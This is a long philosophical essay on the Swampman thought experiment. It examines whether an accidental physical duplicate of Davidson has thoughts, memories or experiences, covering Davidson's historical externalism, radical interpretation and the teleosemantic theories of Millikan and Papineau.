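# Can a mind be created with memories of a past it never had? Swampman and the history-dependence of conscious states

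## The question, and three ways a past can matter

Swampman is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. It describes a person who comes into existence by chance, all at once, with the body, habits and apparent memories of somebody else. Philosophers use it to ask whether a mind needs a past: whether thinking, remembering and feeling depend only on how a creature is now, or also on how it got that way. The story and its name come from the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, who first told it in a lecture in Los Angeles in March 1986. (He claims no originality for the idea, and credits the philosopher Stephen Stich with a very similar example.)

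### The man from the swamp

Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. As his body breaks down into its elements, the tree turns, entirely by coincidence, into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica moves just as Davidson did, and nobody can tell the difference. It walks out of the swamp, meets Davidson's friends, and seems to recognize them and to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and starts producing what look like articles on radical interpretation, Davidson's theory of how someone could work out a stranger's language from scratch.

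Davidson still thinks there is a difference. The replica can't recognize his friends, because it "never cognized anything in the first place", and it can't remember the house. When it makes the sound "house", it doesn't mean what Davidson meant, because it never learned the word in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson even doubts that the replica means anything by its sounds or has thoughts. His reason, roughly, is that words and thoughts get their subject matter from past dealings with things, and the replica has had none.

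Two details of the story matter more than they seem to. One is the coincidence. If a machine had scanned Davidson and built a copy from the scan, the copy's apparent memories would trace back to his life through the machine, and someone could argue that this odd causal chain was good enough. Lightning leaves no chain to argue about. The other detail is the different molecules, which mean that none of Davidson's matter carries over either. The result is an *accidental duplicate*: a physical copy of a person that arises by chance and has no causal link to the original's past. The odds against such an event are absurd, but the argument only needs it to be possible. (Even that much is in dispute.)

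### Feeling, thinking and having lived

"Does Swampman have a mind?" is too coarse a question because it could mean three different things. The first is whether the replica feels anything, such as pain when it stubs its toe. The second is whether its thoughts and apparent memories are about anything, for example whether it is really thinking of Davidson's house when it seems to be. The third is whether it lived the life it seems to remember.

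The answers can differ. Davidson says the replica lacks recognition, memory, meaning and thought, but he doesn't mention pain. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* also leaves open whether Swampman has feelings. Teleosemantics is the view that what a mental state is about depends on its biological function. If functions come from evolution and learning, the paper says, then either Swampman's mental states are about nothing, or he has no mental states at all "except perhaps phenomenal states", meaning feelings. In its author's informal survey, this result was the main thing keeping like-minded colleagues from accepting teleosemantics. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of how hard people find it to believe that Swampman isn't thinking.

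Nearly everyone agrees that Swampman did not live Davidson's life. He is a few minutes old, and he never went to school or learned to drive. Someone could reply that a perfect replica is Davidson and so inherits his biography, but that is mostly an argument about personal identity. The main dispute is whether Swampman, a minute after the lightning strike, could be in the same conscious state that Davidson would have been in if the lightning had missed, even though Swampman only seems to have a past.

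A *conscious state* is how things are for a subject at a time, including what it feels, perceives and seems to remember. Its *phenomenal character* is what it is like to be in that state. *Content* is what a thought, word or experience is about, and how it represents that thing. Suppose Swampman winces at what seems to be a memory of burning his hand on a stove at age six. The sting, the glimpse of a red-hot ring and the sense of long ago all belong to phenomenal character. The content is that a particular stove burned him. If Swampman and Davidson matched in character and differed in content, the moment would be the same from the inside for both, but only Davidson would be thinking of a stove. Much of the dispute is about whether this is possible.

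An *apparent memory* is a state that seems to its subject to be a memory, whether or not the event happened. The term assumes that the subject has experience, because nothing can seem any way to a creature without it. At least one philosopher in this debate, Fred Dretske, thinks Swampman has no experience.

### Red skin, banknotes and a spike of bills

Everyone agrees that earlier events caused Davidson's state of mind, but they disagree about whether different events could have caused the same state.

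An afternoon on the beach can leave a patch of red, tender skin, and a sunlamp can leave one just like it. Such a patch is *produced by its past*, meaning that certain earlier events caused it but it could in principle have come about in another way. If conscious states are like this, a bolt of lightning could create one by chance.

A banknote's past matters differently, because a note is genuine only if the central bank issued it. A copy that matches a genuine note fibre for fibre is still a forgery, even if nobody could find the difference by examining the paper. Being genuine is *constituted by* the note's past. In its abstract, *The Swampman Puzzle and Diachronic Holism* raises the question of how history might impose similar "constitutive conditions" on present mental states. If it does, lightning could make a brain exactly like Davidson's without making his thoughts.

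Davidson gives an example that complicates the contrast. His sunburned skin, he says, may be indistinguishable from the skin of someone who was burned by other means, yet only his is sunburned. The sunburn is still a condition of his skin alone, but describing it as "sunburn" implies that the sun caused it. So the same patch of skin is merely produced by its past when a doctor calls it red and tender, and constituted by its past when she calls it sunburned. We can ask of any mental state which description is at issue. "Remembering the house" seems much like "sunburned", since most people would agree that it requires some earlier contact with the house. "Having an ache" seems more like "red and tender". Whether "thinking about the house" requires such contact is disputed.

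A past can matter in a stronger way if the present state could have come from only one history. Some restaurants used to keep paid bills on a metal spike. Each bill went on at the top, so the order on the spike was the order of payment, and only one sequence of payments could have left that pile. The pile *fixes its past*. Andrew Knight (2019) makes a similar claim about minds in *Killing Science Fiction*, arguing that every conscious state "uniquely determines its history from an earlier conscious state". On that view, a Swampman in Davidson's conscious state would be impossible rather than a forgery.

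The spike is a reliable record only if nobody takes bills off and puts them back in a different order. If that can happen, the same pile has many possible pasts. Anyone who says that conscious states fix their past must therefore explain what in nature rules out the equivalent of reordering the bills. Knight looks for that explanation in quantum physics.

Neither this claim nor the banknote claim implies the other. A genuine note must have come from the central bank, but it may have passed through anybody's hands since, so its being genuine leaves most of its past open. The pile of bills is just paper on a spike, and such a pile could exist without customers having paid in that order. Other histories are excluded only by the rule about how bills go on the spike. So if thoughts need some history, it does not follow that they need exactly one. Nor does the fact that only one history could have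 led to a state make that history part of what the state is.

### An analogy from justice

Political philosophy has a version of the contrast between how things are and how they came about. Robert Nozick asks what makes a distribution of property just (*Distributive Justice*, 1974, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*). People who hold a *current time-slice* principle look only at who has what now. One of Nozick's examples is a utilitarian who ranks distributions by total welfare. On such a principle, any two distributions with the same structure are equally just, so it makes no difference whether Ann has ten and Bob five or the other way round. People who hold a *historical* principle also want to know how Ann and Bob came by their shares. Nozick holds a principle of this kind. He thinks a holding is just if the owner acquired it legitimately from nature, received it by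 legitimate transfer from someone entitled to it, or got it as redress for an earlier injustice.

Nozick supports this with a comparison that fits Swampman surprisingly well. If someone could have deduced a statement by valid steps from true premises, the statement is true whether or not anyone did. But a thief has no right to his victims' goods merely because they could have given them to him. Justice in holdings, Nozick says, "depends upon what actually has happened".

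Nozick's comparison can also be applied to whether a brain state is about something, rather than whether a distribution is just. Swampman's apparent memory of the house could have come from years of living there. If content is like truth, that possible history might be enough for the state to be about the house. If content is like ownership, Swampman is in the thief's position: he has what an honest history would have given him, but he lacks that history.

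The analogy needs care because a time-slice can be large or small. Nozick's covers a whole society. A time-slice view of content could cover the whole present world, including the house down the road, or only what is inside the creature's skin. Content of the second kind is called *narrow* content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines as content that any exact duplicate of a person must share. Someone can reject narrow content and still think history doesn't matter, by holding that a creature's present surroundings help determine what it is thinking about. So showing that content depends partly on things outside the head isn't enough to show that Swampman lacks thoughts.

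The analogy also gives no reason to think that content *is* historical. Property depends on rules about who may take what from whom, and such rules naturally refer to the past. The dispute is over whether a brain state's being about a house also depends on the past.

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman applied Nozick's distinction to states of mind in 1979, when he borrowed the phrase "Current Time-Slice" from him to sort theories of justified belief. On a time-slice theory, whether a belief is justified depends wholly on what is true of the believer at the time. Goldman defends a historical theory, on which it depends on how the belief came about. He points to people who have good reasons for a belief, forget the reasons, and are still justified in believing it. Goldman assumes that the belief is about something and asks whether it is well founded, while the Swampman case raises the prior question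 of whether the belief is about anything at all.

Nozick himself does not seem to have taken that further step, so the application to content is an analogy rather than his own doctrine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes his theories of justice, personal identity and knowledge, but no theory of content. His account of knowledge isn't historical in the relevant sense, because it depends on what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. The nearest thing is a definition of function from his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, quoted in a set of course notes, *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*. On that definition, an effect of an item counts as its function only if a self-regulating mechanism that has this effect as its goal "produced" the item or maintains it. This is partly about origins, but it would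 take a further argument to get from a definition of function to an account of what thoughts are about.

### Which past?

"Swampman has no past" can mean several things, and theories that agree he lacks something important may disagree about what it is. He has no individual history of learning. Nobody ever taught him the word "house", for example. He also has no lineage, meaning no ancestors who survived and bred because their brains or eyes did something useful. The blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* combines the two, describing him as having "neither ancestry nor learning history".

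A creature can have an evolutionary history without much history of learning, or the reverse. A newborn baby has a long lineage but has learned very little, while Swampman, after ten years in Davidson's house, would have learned a great deal but would still have no lineage. Davidson would count him as a thinker by then, because he says the replica "simply needs time" to acquire the causal history that thinking about things requires. A theory that relied on evolution alone could never count him as one.

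Knight has in mind a complete physical history, which is much more demanding than learning or ancestry because it includes the outcomes of quantum events that the person never noticed. Two people with the same lessons and the same ancestors could still have different physical histories.

Five positions divide the field:

- Davidson holds that thought and meaning require a history of causal dealings with the world, so that Swampman, when he first walks out of the swamp, has no thoughts.
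- Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do, which leaves Swampman's states without any.
- Dretske extends the requirement from thought to experience, and concludes that a new Swampman feels nothing either.
- Other philosophers say that the present state is enough: an exact duplicate of a conscious person has the same experiences, and on some versions the same thoughts, wherever it came from.
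- Knight holds that only one stream of consciousness could lead from a person's earlier conscious state to the present one, so that nobody could make Davidson's conscious state afresh, by lightning or in any other way.

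## Davidson: thought and meaning need a causal past

Davidson introduced Swampman in a lecture, published in 1987 as "Knowing One's Own Mind", that is mainly about self-knowledge. People normally know what they believe or want without checking evidence, and nobody else knows it that way. In the 1970s several philosophers had argued that what a person thinks depends partly on things outside her, including things she knows nothing about. Davidson agreed, and wanted to show that she could still know her own mind. The Swampman passage takes up two paragraphs and a footnote. The argument that thought needs a past runs through the rest of the essay and mostly concerns ordinary speakers.

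### Water and twater

Davidson was responding to a story that Hilary Putnam told in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its rivers and taps is some compound other than H2O. Davidson calls it "twater". A woman on Earth has a physical double on Twin Earth, who learned the word "water" in the same way but from twater. Neither woman knows any chemistry. (The double's body ought to contain twater too, which would spoil the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) tells readers to ignore this as an accident of the example.)

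Each woman looks at a glass and says, "Here's a glass of water." Both speak the truth, although there is no water on Twin Earth, so they must mean different things by the sentence. Both are sincere, so they also believe different things. Yet nothing inside them accounts for the difference. An example from the encyclopedia makes the same point without an imaginary planet. "Chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between American and British English. An American and a Briton who can't tell the two salad greens apart may therefore be alike inside, in every way that matters, and still mean different plants when they praise "chicory".

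Twin Earth alone doesn't show that the past matters. The women learned their words in different places, but they are also in different places now, so their present surroundings might explain the difference in meaning. Davidson separates the two factors in passing. If the women have switched planets, he says, each is wrong when she calls the stuff in front of her "water". The Earth woman's word still refers to what she grew up with, even though she is now looking at twater.

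Anyone who shares that judgement has a reason to think that history helps determine what "water" refers to. But the judgement concerns a single word in an imagined case, and Davidson admits that the word is open to dispute. Someone could insist that "water" covers anything close enough to water to drink and swim in. Davidson wanted a more general argument that didn't depend on such cases.

### Sightings of the moon

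Davidson holds that causal interactions between people and things establish the basic connection between words and things. Suppose that sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause somebody to accept a sentence as true. Then the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon", and the thought it expresses is probably that the moon is there. These conclusions are only probable because people can make mistakes or rely on hearsay. Not every word needs a direct causal link, since a person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. But Davidson claims that all thought and language must rest on some "direct historical connections".

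Davidson has two reasons for thinking that meaning depends on a causal past. First, a child learns "apple" by hearing it and trying it out in the presence of apples. In a companion essay, "The Myth of the Subjective", he insists that this is also part of why the word refers to apples. If the presence of snakes has trained someone to apply a word, the word refers to snakes. Second, to work out what a speaker means, a listener has to begin with what prompts the speaker's words, so if causes didn't tie words to things, nobody could find out what anybody else meant.

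This is why Davidson remarks that "no science fiction or thought experiments are required". A critic's strong feeling that Swampman can think does not address this evidence, though an incredible conclusion is still a reason to recheck the premises. Davidson isn't entirely consistent, however. A few pages later he says that Swampman "shows more directly" than Putnam's cases that physically similar people can differ in what they think, but it could show this only to someone who already accepted the principle. By 1999 he was writing that he regretted such "sorties into science fiction", in a passage quoted in *Davidson's Externalisms* (Borgoni and Souza 2009).

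Applied to Swampman, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In the basic cases, what a word means depends on what has caused the speaker to apply it.
2. All other words depend on the basic ones for their meaning.
3. People can generally put their thoughts into words, so what holds of meaning holds of thought.
4. When Swampman first appears, nothing has ever caused him to apply any word.
5. So he means nothing by his words and has no thoughts.

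Step 2 makes the conclusion sweeping. Davidson imagines a man who can't tell a porcupine from an echidna. On seeing either, the man might think only that here is an animal with four feet and quills. Even if that thought needs no history with porcupines, Davidson argues that it needs some history, because words like "feet" and "quills" also got their meanings from past dealings. So Swampman, who has no past, can't have even these vaguer thoughts.

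Step 1 is the weak point, because "causes" is ambiguous. A sentence that the moon "causes" someone to accept could be one that it *has* caused him to accept or one that it *would*. No sighting of the moon has ever caused Swampman to say anything, but if the moon came out from behind a cloud, he would say "There's the moon", just as Davidson would have. The facts about how children learn show that the past produces the meanings of our words. Davidson's conclusion about Swampman requires that the past constitute those meanings, and it isn't obvious that any fact about children could show that.

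### Recognizing, remembering and feeling

Recognition and memory are easier cases. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, borrows the idea of a "rooted property" from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A thing can have such a property at one time only if it also exists at some other time. Examples include being divorced, taking a second holiday in the same town, remembering one's father and recognizing a friend. Swampman can't remember a father or recognize a friend, because he didn't exist earlier and so never met them.

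Leclerc puts knowing the meaning of a word on the same list as remembering and recognizing. This is a much bigger claim, because a critic can agree that Swampman never *learned* English and still say that he understands it. Almost by definition, Swampman remembers and recognizes nothing, but the conclusion that he thinks nothing follows only if the principle about causes is right.

Davidson doesn't say whether Swampman has feelings. His argument doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns states that are about something, and an ache needn't be about anything. Leclerc says that Swampman is a conscious being with sensations, but this is Leclerc's own view, not Davidson's.

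It is less clear whether Swampman could have apparent memories. Davidson writes that the replica can't know his friends' names, "though of course it seems to". This fits his view if he means that it seems so to the friends. But if it seems to Swampman himself that the woman waving at him is called Anna, he is already having a thought about someone, which Davidson's view rules out. So on that view Swampman could have at most the sensory part of an apparent memory, such as the red glow of the stove, the sting and perhaps a feeling of familiarity, but not the thought that this once happened to him. Davidson doesn't discuss whether that would be enough to put Swampman in the same conscious state as the original.

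### Knowing your own thoughts

The Earth woman couldn't say what distinguishes water from twater. If her history settles which of them she is thinking about, and she can't inspect that history by reflecting, how does she know what she thinks? Putnam concluded that she has full authority only over a "narrow" part of her mind, the part she shares with her double. Davidson finds two assumptions behind this conclusion. The first is that a thought identified by its relation to something outside the head isn't wholly in the head. The second is that the mind can't grasp a thought that isn't wholly there in the way that authority requires.

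Davidson rejects the first assumption with his sunburn example. A sunburn is a condition of the skin even though we identify it by its cause, and a thought could be an event in the brain in the same way. Leclerc objects that three claims can't all be true: that the two brains are alike, that the two minds differ, and that mental events are brain events. Whether they conflict depends on how we read the third claim. If it means that a brain's present condition settles what its owner thinks, they do conflict, and Davidson has to reject the third claim, as he does. But he can still hold that each particular thought is some particular brain event. Davidson's brain event and Swampman's are separate events with different causes, so one can be a thought about a house while the other isn't.

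Davidson himself raises a problem with the sunburn example. A doctor who could examine only the skin couldn't tell whether the sun had burned it, and a thinker looking at her own thought might likewise be unable to see where it came from. Davidson answers that she isn't looking at anything. The objection assumes that the mind is a kind of theatre in which the self watches objects go by, so that anyone who misidentified the object would not know what she was thinking. He thinks we should drop this picture, and compares beliefs with weights. When we say that the Koh-i-Noor diamond weighs 109 carats, we relate it to the number 109, but the number isn't inside the diamond. Similarly, when we say what a woman believes, we relate her to a sentence or a proposition, and she needn't be acquainted with it.

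Davidson's positive explanation starts from the difference between a speaker and her listeners. A listener has to work out what she applies "water" to, and may get it wrong. The speaker doesn't have to work this out, because her word means whatever she regularly applies it to. She can mistake a glass of gin for water, but she can't be misapplying her own word most of the time. Leclerc, who calls Davidson's answer a breakthrough, adds that a thought about another thought inherits that thought's content. When she reflects that she is thinking about water, the same history fixes what "water" means in the reflection and in the original thought, so it must mean the same thing in both.

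This seems to me a good explanation of how she can know *what* she is thinking without knowing the thought's history. It explains less well how she knows that she is thinking at all. Swampman would say "I'm thinking about my house" with complete confidence, but on Davidson's view he would have no thought to know about.

### When would Swampman start to think?

Davidson doesn't say how much time Swampman needs before he counts as a thinker. One encounter with an object wouldn't be enough. Verheggen (2017) explains in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that, for Davidson, the meaning of an expression depends on how the speaker uses it in many circumstances and alongside many other expressions. If a stranger shouts "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit", "something furry" or "something cute". So Swampman's thoughts would presumably arrive gradually and in groups, with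 no exact starting date.

In later work Davidson added that nobody could have thoughts without having talked with another person about a world they share. He called this *triangulation*. Many things play a part in causing a speaker to say "rabbit", including the rabbit, its colour, its surface and the light reaching her eyes. Her word is about the rabbit because a second person also responds to the rabbit, and she responds to that person. Without the second person, Davidson says, there is no answer to the question of what she is responding to. If he is right, a Swampman who stayed alone in the swamp would never start thinking, but one who went home and talked to Davidson's friends might start fairly soon.

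Davidson doesn't work out whether Swampman's new history would give content to his old apparent memories, but his principle suggests a partial answer. Suppose Swampman has an apparent memory of burning a hand on a stove at the age of six. In the swamp, it is about nothing. After some months of cooking and conversation, "stove", "hand" and "burn" have their usual meanings when he uses them. If the image then comes back and he says "I burned my hand on a stove when I was six", he says something meaningful but false. He still isn't thinking of the particular stove in Davidson's childhood, because his cooking doesn't connect him with it. His apparent memories of Davidson's house, however, can come to be about that house because he moves into it, though he is wrong that he lived there before the lightning. In both cases, he can remember only what has happened to him since the lightning.

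*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* offers a way for Swampman to have thoughts immediately. Interpreters often work out what someone meant by a word from how she uses it later, and then apply that reading to her earlier remarks. Swampman will apply "water" to water. On this view, his lack of a history doesn't stop the word from meaning water from the start, because he has no earlier use that counts against that reading. The Earth woman who has just switched planets does have earlier uses of "water", and they outweigh what she is now inclined to call by that name.

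The proposal is attractive because it keeps both common reactions, that the twins mean different things and that Swampman means something. It still limits what he can think about. The paper suggests that a duplicate who appeared 20,000 years ago on an empty planet could perhaps think about toasters, but not about Memphis. I doubt that later use is what gives Swampman's words their meaning. Suppose a second bolt of lightning destroys him after two minutes. Either his word "water" meant nothing, or it meant water because of how he *would* have used it later. The paper refers to "expected" future behaviour, which points to the second answer. If so, his present dispositions are enough to give his words meaning, as long as he has no past that overrides them.

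### A different spot in the swamp

All this assumes that Swampman would behave as Davidson would have, which *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* (2019) denies. When the lightning strikes, Davidson's brain has registered where he is standing and which tree is in front of him. Swampman's brain is an exact copy, but Swampman is standing somewhere else, so almost everything he perceives would clash with what his brain has registered. The paper predicts a creature "born in total confusion, even insanity". It adds that he would at first have no present. William James had pointed out that the present we experience is a short stretch of time rather than an instant, and Swampman would not yet have existed that long.

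The paper considers the obvious reply that Swampman would be no more disoriented than Davidson would have been if the lightning had knocked him out and he had come to in another part of the swamp. It answers that Swampman comes into being instantly, with no gap in which he could have moved, so his disorientation would go much deeper. I don't find this convincing. People who wake up in an ambulance are confused for a while and then recover. The lightning also copied Davidson's limbs, so Swampman's are arranged as his brain registers them, and the mismatch is mainly in what he sees around him.

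In any case, we could change the story by putting a matching tree in front of Swampman, or by having him appear exactly where Davidson stood. The paper objects that a Swampman who took over Davidson's place and past without a gap would just be Davidson under another name. But we can give him the place without the past. He would still be an accidental duplicate, which is all the argument needs, so the change of location does no real harm to Davidson's case. The objection about location also assumes that Swampman's brain states are already about places, which Davidson denies. Without that assumption, Swampman could not have *wrong* information about where he is.

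The point about time is stronger. If an experience takes a fraction of a second, Swampman can't share one with Davidson at the first instant, so we should compare short stretches of their lives instead. But that only delays the comparison by a moment.

### The interpreter who couldn't tell

A more serious difficulty comes from Davidson's own theory of radical interpretation. The interpreter notes which sentences a speaker accepts as true and what is going on around him when he does. She assumes he is mostly right about his surroundings, an assumption Davidson calls the principle of charity. From this she builds a theory of the conditions under which each of his sentences is true. Verheggen stresses that Davidson meant the exercise to show what meaning consists in, as well as how people discover it.

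Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig (2007), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, describe the interpreter's basic evidence as the speaker's dispositions to behave and the character of his environment. They have good support in Davidson, who wrote that meaning is "entirely determined by observable behavior". In a book two years earlier, they had pointed out that an interpreter with a correct theory of Davidson's speech would arrive at the same theory for Swampman's, because Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions and, once he gets home, Davidson's surroundings. The theory of interpretation therefore implies that Swampman means house by "house", which contradicts the thought experiment's implication that he means nothing.

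According to *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Lepore and Ludwig hold that Davidson could also require a speaker to have the right history, but the interpreter's standpoint would then no longer be fundamental. The other constraints on the interpreter come from what it takes to be an agent with beliefs and desires, while a demand for history would need some other basis. They would rather give up Swampman and the historical view. Borgoni and Souza find a similar conflict with Davidson's principle of charity, on which understanding someone's speech already means crediting him with many true beliefs. Everyone who chats with Swampman does this, and if the thought experiment is right, they are all mistaken. They wouldn't normally find out, since people don't check a speaker's past before they understand him.

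Davidson once protested that he had never argued that "radical interpretability is a condition of interpretability". Lepore and Ludwig quote the remark but think that much of his other work counts against it. Even taken at face value, it doesn't help him here. It allows for speakers whom no radical interpreter could understand, whereas a radical interpreter would understand Swampman perfectly even though he supposedly says nothing. Verheggen replies to Lepore and Ludwig differently, arguing that Davidson's view was historical from the beginning. She cites his 1991 statement that "the history of causal interactions with the environment" partly determines the contents of our thoughts. This is good evidence that Davidson saw no conflict between radical interpretation and his historical view, but there could still be one.

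A better defence might be that interpretation takes time. The interpreter needs many observations, and while she makes them Swampman is dealing with herons, houses and friends. By the time she has finished, he has a history, and her theory is true of him. She would go wrong only if she applied it to his first words. This defence limits the conflict to Swampman's early days but doesn't remove it, because Davidson counts potential as well as actual behaviour as evidence, and Swampman has all of Davidson's potential behaviour from the start.

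Nathaniel Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, thinks the problem is deeper than Lepore and Ludwig realized. He finds two accounts in Davidson of how a word's meaning depends on people's responses. On one, it depends on how a suitable subject *could* respond under suitable conditions, and on the other, on how a subject *did* respond. The two accounts seldom lead to different conclusions about ordinary speakers, because people are mostly disposed to respond as their past has trained them to. They lead to opposite conclusions about Swampman. The ambiguity is much the same as in the moon example, where "causes" could mean "has caused" or "would cause".

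Davidson has to choose whether possible or actual responses determine thought and meaning. If possible responses do, Swampman has thoughts as soon as he appears, which is Jerry Fodor's view. Davidson would then need a new explanation of why the Earth woman on Twin Earth still means water, since her dispositions match her double's. If actual responses do, Swampman's first words mean nothing, and the interpreter, though generally reliable, could be wrong about a being created by a freak lightning strike. Davidson would still have to choose if he dropped the thought experiment, because he said that the principle stood without it. To defend the historical answer, he needs a reason why past dealings should matter to meaning beyond the dispositions they leave behind, and his remarks about how children learn words don't provide one.

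## Millikan and Papineau: content comes from evolved function

Davidson's account doesn't explain why the content of a thought should depend on the past. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who each published a theory of mental content in 1984, offer a reason. They think a mental state is about something in much the way that an organ has a function, and biologists commonly identify an organ's function by its history. If so, a thought's content depends on history for the same ordinary reason that a kidney's function does.

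### What a heart is for

Hearts reliably pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is what they are for. The usual explanation is historical. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, who inherited similar hearts, and the thumping was a side effect of the pumping. Pumping is therefore the heart's *selected function*, meaning the effect that led selection or learning to preserve earlier instances of a trait.

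An organ can have a selected function that it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if a defect stops it from secreting any. If a gland's function were just whatever it is now disposed to do, this gland would not count as defective. Two organs could therefore behave alike today, but because of their different histories, only one of them would be broken.

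In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a rival account, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some complex activity of the system we are analysing. This account doesn't depend on history, because we can learn what a heart contributes to circulation by studying a body as it is now. Critics object that Cummins can't explain malfunction. Some of his defenders answer that a malfunctioning organ is just a statistically unusual one, and others that biology can do without the idea of malfunction. The choice between these accounts matters for Swampman, because his heart pumps as well as anyone's but has no evolutionary history.

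### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, recalls a 1959 study which found that a frog will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, but will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. If an experimenter rolls a pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, it seems natural to say that the frog has made a mistake.

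The simplest causal theory of content can't allow for this. It holds that a state of the frog's brain represents whatever causes it. Both flies and the pellet cause the state, so it must represent flies-or-pellets, and the frog was right. The same would be true of anything else that fooled the frog. Likewise, if a person's "cat" thoughts are about whatever causes them, she makes no mistake when she takes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. But a state that could never be wrong doesn't seem to represent anything. A theory of content therefore has to separate the right causes from the wrong ones, and it can't do so by relying on what somebody takes the state to mean, since that would assume what the theory is meant to explain.

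Millikan separates them by looking at the system that *uses* the brain state, here the frog's machinery for catching prey. Selection favoured that machinery because it fed ancestral frogs, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. So the state means, roughly, that there is frog food over there, and the pellet makes it false. The state only had to be right often enough in the past for selection to favour snapping, so it need not have been reliable.

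Papineau starts from desires instead. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the desire it works with. Suppose a desire for food and some belief together send a woman to her fridge. The trip will satisfy her desire only if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The theory has trouble with new desires. If someone wants to do something that nobody has wanted to do before, the desire has no history of selection, so it seems to be a desire for nothing in particular. Papineau can answer that people build new desires out of old concepts, which do have a history. But he then has to explain why some thoughts get their content from their parts and others get it as wholes.

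Karen Neander, another defender of the approach, disagrees with Millikan about the frog. A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. Neander concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly, while a brain-damaged frog that lunges at the experimenter's hand misrepresents it. Paul Pietroski made a related point in 1992 with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each dawn to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's brain state means "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds that absurd, since a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one if it did.

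These are serious disagreements about *which* content selection provides. For Swampman they hardly matter, because he has had no selection of any kind.

### The double without a heart

Millikan drew this conclusion in 1984, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, two years before Davidson's lecture. She imagined randomly moving molecules coming together by accident to form your exact physical double. The double would have no beliefs, hopes or intentions, and strictly speaking no heart or liver, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. Millikan added that its state of consciousness might well be exactly like yours, and might even have to be. So she did not think that a conscious state needs a past. If the double seemed to recall a hot stove, the sting and the red glow could be just as they are for you, but they would not be about a stove.

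*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* illustrates the reasoning with a medical case. A man is having a heart attack, caused by a clot in a coronary artery, when a chance duplicate of him appears, clot and all, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, because the pump in the duplicate's chest was never supposed to do anything. We are tempted to call it a failing heart only because it looks so much like one. The same reasoning applies to the duplicate's brain. A state has content only if there is a standard by which it can be right or wrong, and on this theory the standard comes from selected functions. The duplicate has no selected functions, so none of its states is about anything.

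Many people will find the claim about the heart hard to accept. Christopher Boorse anticipated the case in 1976, when he imagined we discovered that lions had sprung into existence in a single unparalleled leap. He thought we would still say what the parts of a lion are for. That judgement fits a view like Cummins's better than Millikan's, though a historical theorist could reply that later lions would have had plenty of ancestors for selection to act on.

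Papineau counts learning as a kind of selection, which suggests that Swampman might soon acquire content. But Millikan and Neander hold that learning has to build on perceptual abilities that evolution has already given functions. Swampman has no such abilities, so he can only "replica-learn", behaving as if he were learning but acquiring only replica beliefs.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* goes to the other extreme and has Swampman lack thoughts only very briefly. Suppose he appears in front of a tree and, within a few eye movements, brings its edges into focus. This success gives his brain a reason to keep using the same structures, and on this view that feedback is enough for them to represent edges. He then acquires other contents one at a time, as he makes contact with different things. His apparent wish to climb a beech could be about beeches once he has asked a passer-by where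 to find one. This stretches the notion of selection a long way. Selection normally keeps one thing in preference to another, and it is hard to see what the structures have been preferred to after a second of successful looking. The proposal also doesn't explain how his apparent memory of the stove could be about the one in Davidson's childhood, since it gets no feedback from that stove.

### Eating swamp people

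The obvious objection is that Swampman does have beliefs. He answers questions, makes plans and changes his mind when someone gives him a good reason. Louise Antony titled her contribution to a 1996 symposium on the case "Equal Rights for Swamp-Persons".

A year later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offered a more practical version, which Papineau describes and tries to answer in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001). Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to restore patients' ability to form certain beliefs. One night stray molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect replica of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. If the patient later found out, it would be absurd for her to complain that her new beliefs lacked the right evolutionary history, since she got what she wanted. So people don't seem to care about a belief's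 history of selection.

Papineau used to give the standard reply that a good enough theory can overrule a few intuitions. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, shook his confidence by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even without beliefs, and that this would be reason enough not to. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Most people object to killing a person because a person has plans, projects and relationships, all of which require states that are about something.

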